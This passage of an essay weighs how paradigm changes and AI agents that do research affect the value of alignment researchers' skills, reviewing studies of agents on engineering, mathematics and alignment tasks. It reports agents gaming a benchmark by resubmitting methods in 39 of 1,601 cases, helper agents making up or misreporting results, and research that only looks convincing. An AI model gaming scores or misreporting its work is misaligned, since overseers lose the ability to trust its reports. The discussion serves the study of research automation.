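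More generally, let d be the fraction of output lost at first, R the number of years it takes to regain it, and H the number of years that matter. The share of work lost is

dR / (2H) if H is at least R, and d(1 − H / (2R)) if H is shorter than R.

With three years of relearning instead of one, the losses are much larger.

| Time to regain lost output | Work lost over five years | Work lost over one year |
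|---|---|---|
| One year | 7% | 35% |
| Three years | 21% | 58% |

Over five years, the speed of relearning matters as much as the amount of knowledge lost. Someone who started again from nothing, as Wentworth thought Olah's team had, would lose 10 percent of five years' work if they recovered within a year. Someone who kept 30 percent of their output but took three years to recover would lose more than twice as much. If good general skills shorten the second person's relearning from three years to one, they save 0.7 of a year's work over the five years, in addition to what they contribute at other times.

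Over a single year, how much the researcher keeps becomes more important. If relearning takes three years, halving the initial loss from 70 to 35 percent would cut the first year's losses from 58 to 29 percent. Shortening relearning to one year would cut them only to 35 percent. People who expect dangerous AI soon after a paradigm change therefore have more reason to worry about knowledge specific to one paradigm than people who expect decades of further research. People who expect dangerous AI before any paradigm change have the least reason to worry, because their knowledge would stay useful for as long as it mattered.

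The calculation treats every year of work as equally important, which may be wrong. Developers could be deploying a powerful new kind of system while researchers are still learning how it works, and mistakes made at that time could be the hardest to correct. A loss of 7 percent over five years would then be more serious than it sounds.

The limited evidence on relearning suggests that it takes closer to one year than to three. New Iterators need six months or more, although they can learn from colleagues who already understand the systems. Olah's group had nobody to teach it about the inside of transformers, and it took about a year to produce a first account of very small ones. Both cases involve able people, and neither shows how long they needed to regain their earlier productivity.

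Researchers with better taste lose more work in a paradigm change, even though the percentage lost is the same for everyone. In the multiplicative model, someone with 3.7 times the median taste who takes a year to recover loses as much output as a median researcher produces in 1.3 years. So the field loses the most when the people with the best judgment can't apply it to the new paradigm, and they have the most to gain from learning about the new systems early.

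### Did a new paradigm arrive within five years?

How often researchers would face this problem depends on how often paradigms change. Wentworth predicted in 2022 that the next change was less than five years away. He pointed out that in the previous ten years, AI research had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to transformers and language models. Even if transformer language models turned out to be the most likely route to human-level AI, he expected major qualitative shifts along the way.

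The prediction's five years end in 2027, and as of October 2026 the leading systems are still large language models pretrained on text. If a new paradigm means something as different from a language model as a language model is from an image classifier, the prediction is close to failing.

It did better on qualitative shifts. In 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback was only beginning to shape the models people used. Developers have since added heavy training on tasks a program can check, which produced reasoning models, and have built agents that act over long periods. These changes gave alignment researchers new subjects to study, such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. But a researcher who understood attention and the residual stream in 2022 could still use that knowledge in 2026, and probably lost much less than 70 percent of their output.

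A near miss on the stricter reading is only weak evidence that Wentworth was wrong about the pace of change. Two shifts in ten years is an average of one every five years. If shifts arrive at random at that rate, there is still a probability of

e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

that none will arrive in a given five-year period. With so few shifts to count, nobody can estimate the rate well, and part of the disagreement is about which ones to count.

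Forecasters still take the possibility of a larger change seriously. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that he is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of the current paradigm, because developers have overcome one supposed limit after another in the last ten years. But he considers two limits plausible: unlike humans, current systems don't keep learning while people use them, and they need far more data to learn. Progress on either might come from small improvements to language models or from something quite new. In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that going from AI that matches the best programmers to AI that matches the best researchers would be a scientific problem, which might require a different architecture or learning algorithm.

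The last few years show why it can be a mistake to put off learning until the next paradigm arrives. Suppose a researcher in early 2022 could have spent six months learning about transformers, producing nothing in that time, and then worked twice as productively. By the middle of 2026 they would have done eight years' work at their original pace. If they had skipped the training because a new paradigm was coming, they would have done four and a half. Wentworth didn't recommend skipping it, and he continues to use a framework that he expects to be replaced. But a reader of his post who skipped the training because of his forecast would have lost three and a half years' work.

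## Does the answer change when AI systems do much of the research?

A researcher who learned about transformers in 2022 gained an advantage because few others could work on them. By 2026, AI agents could do a good deal of that work. Expertise can therefore lose much of its value without any change in how developers build AI.

### Surviving a change and staying scarce

A skill can survive a paradigm change but stop being scarce if the people who need it can easily get the same work done another way. Suppose fixing a faulty training run saves a laboratory $5,000. If only one available person can fix it, that person's skill is worth up to $5,000 to the laboratory. If an AI agent can fix it equally well for $20, the skill is worth at most $20, even though the person knows as much as before and could probably fix training runs under a new paradigm too.

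Knowledge of a system that a company built last month may stay scarce for longer, even if it is useless in three years, because AI models can't have learned it from published text.

General skills could even be the first to stop being scarce. People use them in many fields, so developers have plenty of examples to train models on and many customers for the result. They can still be necessary, though. Someone who can't program at all will find it hard to notice that an agent's code tests the wrong thing.

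### Engineering

The clearest evidence about engineering comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on the main research questions of two papers. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the answers could not have been in the agents' training data. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes inaccurate on new data.

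An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credits for experiments. It could search the web, start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people running the study stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents' performance surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

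The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to build the alarm, failed, and concluded that no such alarm was possible, which its grader called "a huge leap".

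Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures. The agents misjudged what would make a publishable paper, responded unimaginatively when a design didn't work, and didn't abandon failing approaches. They also managed their time and money badly, leaving more than half the model budget unspent, and forgot instructions as the days went on. Better software might fix the last two. The first three are failures of research taste, in the broad sense that includes knowing when to give up.

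AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave serious criticisms about as much weight as minor ones. But they were honest about their results. They withdrew attractive claims that failed later tests, and the lead agents caught the five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misreported something. So they showed some experimental rigor, but they did not usually ask whether an experiment was large enough to settle the question.

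Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The team disclosed this and repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made similar mistakes but did find a realistic dataset. The engineering result is hard to attribute to bias because it goes against those members' doubts. It suggests that the ability to get experiments running, which employers still pay a lot for, is becoming much less scarce.

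### Mathematics

AI systems have also begun to produce major mathematical results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive, though not without controversy.

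OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can run this check, so it is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance. It can't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem, so people still have to compare the two. Two weeks after publication, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct, but a full independent review would be better evidence.

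They also said they had learned very little from it. The paper is 166 pages long and very hard to follow, and one mathematician who uses AI in his research said it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Mathematicians had hoped that solving the problem would give them new tools for understanding complicated flows, but the proof has not yet done so.

Alignment researchers would face a similar problem, since even a machine-checked proof that a system is safe can use the wrong definition of "safe" or describe the wrong system. Finding and checking long arguments, which is one part of mathematical maturity, is becoming a less scarce skill, even though it would apply under any paradigm. The ability to turn a vague worry into a good definition may stay scarce for longer, but the Navier–Stokes result is poor evidence either way, because mathematicians had stated that problem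 precisely long before any AI worked on it. One success is also little evidence of how often such a system fails.

### Inventing alignment methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on alignment research. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and several benchmarks for each. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the others.

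The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these shares by a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that neglects one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57 percent, but its geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, or 40 percent.

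For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

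Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the agents. The agents learned from every result, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

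A second experiment is more informative about the value of human judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced researcher's hunch about where to start adds little when agents can quickly try and score many alternatives. It doesn't mean that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read a survey of methods that people had published.

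The agents mostly adapted published work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an earlier paper by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping to score higher by chance. No cheating method ended up among the reported results, but someone had to think of checking for cheating.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier project in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents also had a measurable goal. Chen and colleagues warn that their own findings may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure, and that researchers at leading companies might have offered stronger ideas.

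### Designing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated experiment design from programming. The person or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did the rest for everyone. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks, had a score to improve. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt served as the human standard.

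They measured taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing time and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results compared with the experts' has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

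The experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it labeled none as having a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result reflects the tasks more than a human advantage.

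The tasks were unusually easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in versions of four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder versions, but a drop of that size would put the model behind the experts again. The study also didn't test whether anyone could choose a good problem.

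A 2026 experiment gave models more freedom. Seven models saw only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and had to predict the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. The five they missed linked the finding to inoculation prompting, a technique that asks a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so unasked later. Even after seeing one of these five claims, three of the strongest models usually missed the rest.

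A reader noticed that the main figure wrongly marked Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper that came out that December. The experimenter admitted that the memorization check had been poor and ran another, in which no model could name any of that paper's authors. The reader agreed that memorization probably hadn't affected the main results, but was more concerned that the experiment used few papers and that its instructions might not have brought out the models' full ability. A deeper problem is that the test rewards guessing what particular researchers did. A model could propose an excellent experiment that they never thought of and get no credit.

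Kanke (2026) avoided that problem in *rTaste* by running the models' own proposals. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked them. Other agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. A panel of AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, both alone and as teams.

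These models can propose worthwhile experiments but aren't much good at telling which are best. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the panel's favorite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the agent had written first. However, no person judged the experiments, and two of the three models on the panel were also among the six that Kanke tested, so the panel may share the tested models' blind spots.

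### Does judgment gain value as execution becomes cheap?

Many people expect good judgment to become more valuable as AI makes research easier to carry out, as do most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed in 2025. The argument is that if research output is judgment multiplied by the ability to run experiments, a large increase in that ability makes each unit of judgment worth more.

That is true only up to a point. Suppose exactly one of 100 ideas works. A researcher without taste tests them in random order, but one with taste can first rule out 80 that don't work.

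| Ideas the team can afford to test | Chance of success without taste | Chance of success with taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

As experiments become cheaper, the advantage of taste grows from 4 to 80 percentage points, then shrinks to nothing, because a team that can test everything doesn't need to choose. The runs that started from human ideas look like the bottom of the table, where taste gives no advantage. The agents could try so many methods that a good starting point no longer mattered.

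The table assumes that tests reliably show which idea works. If 5 percent of the bad ideas pass by luck, testing all 100 produces about five false successes along with the real one. Repeating the tests would remove most of these, but it wouldn't help if the benchmark were flawed. For example, a method that only makes a model look honest would pass every time if the benchmark measured only how honest the model looks.

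*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the research could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a system when they hadn't. The problem gets worse as research becomes easier to carry out, because the same number of people have to check more work that looks convincing.

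So judgment about what to measure and whether to believe the measurement gains the most value. Judgment about which of several methods is most promising for a well-measured goal gains less, and its value may already have peaked. The failed papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fit this account, because the agents had the engineering ability they needed but no reliable score to follow.

### Will AI systems acquire judgment next?

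The opposite view is that judgment is simply the next skill AI systems will acquire. The TasteVal results are the best evidence for it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also used Claude Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly behind the experts. Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high, so agents may already be capable of better work than the two rejected papers suggest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

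Progress looks less regular where no score guides the work. When Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with what research communities went on to publish, models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did. Some of the later models were small, inexpensive versions, so this isn't a fair measure of the best systems. It is still a reason not to assume that each new model will have better taste because it is better at coding.

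Kanke cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It found no sign that any of them let AI agents set research priorities or budgets. The companies may have doubted the agents' judgment, or they may have wanted people to remain responsible for such decisions. If responsibility was the reason, people would keep making these decisions even after agents could make them well.

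People don't necessarily have much of the judgment that models lack. When experts tried to predict which of two methods would work, they did no better than chance. An AI system needs only to match the researchers a laboratory can hire, and on some tasks that standard may be low. For now, the evidence supports automating judgment wherever someone has built a trustworthy score. The evidence is too limited to show how long people will keep an advantage in choosing problems and judging unscored results, or in some cases whether they have one.

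### Relearning with AI assistance

AI assistance might also make knowledge of a particular paradigm quicker to replace. If a paradigm change cuts a researcher's output by 70 percent and AI assistance shortens recovery from a year to six months, the output lost over five years falls from 7 percent to 3.5 percent. None of these studies measured how quickly people learn about an unfamiliar system, so the evidence is indirect.

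Knowledge of tools should be the quickest to replace. The experts in TasteVal ran experiments by describing them in words to an AI coder, which did the programming. Someone who can work this way may not need to learn a new software library. The experts still had to know what to ask for, however. They already had experience related to their tasks, and they spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began.

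Assistance could also speed up the slower kind of learning, in which researchers develop expectations about how a system behaves. If agents returned two results a day, a researcher could get feedback on 50 experiments in five weeks instead of five months. Agents could also complete whole projects faster, but the feedback might be misleading. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up on reasonable hypotheses after weak tests, and a researcher who trusted those results would have learned to dismiss good ideas.

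AI systems may be least helpful just after a paradigm change, because they rely heavily on what people have already written. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from their agents' work on sycophancy, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A new kind of system would have hardly any literature to survey, and agents might fall back on methods for the old one. They would need to run experiments to find out what had changed, as a person would, though they could run many more.
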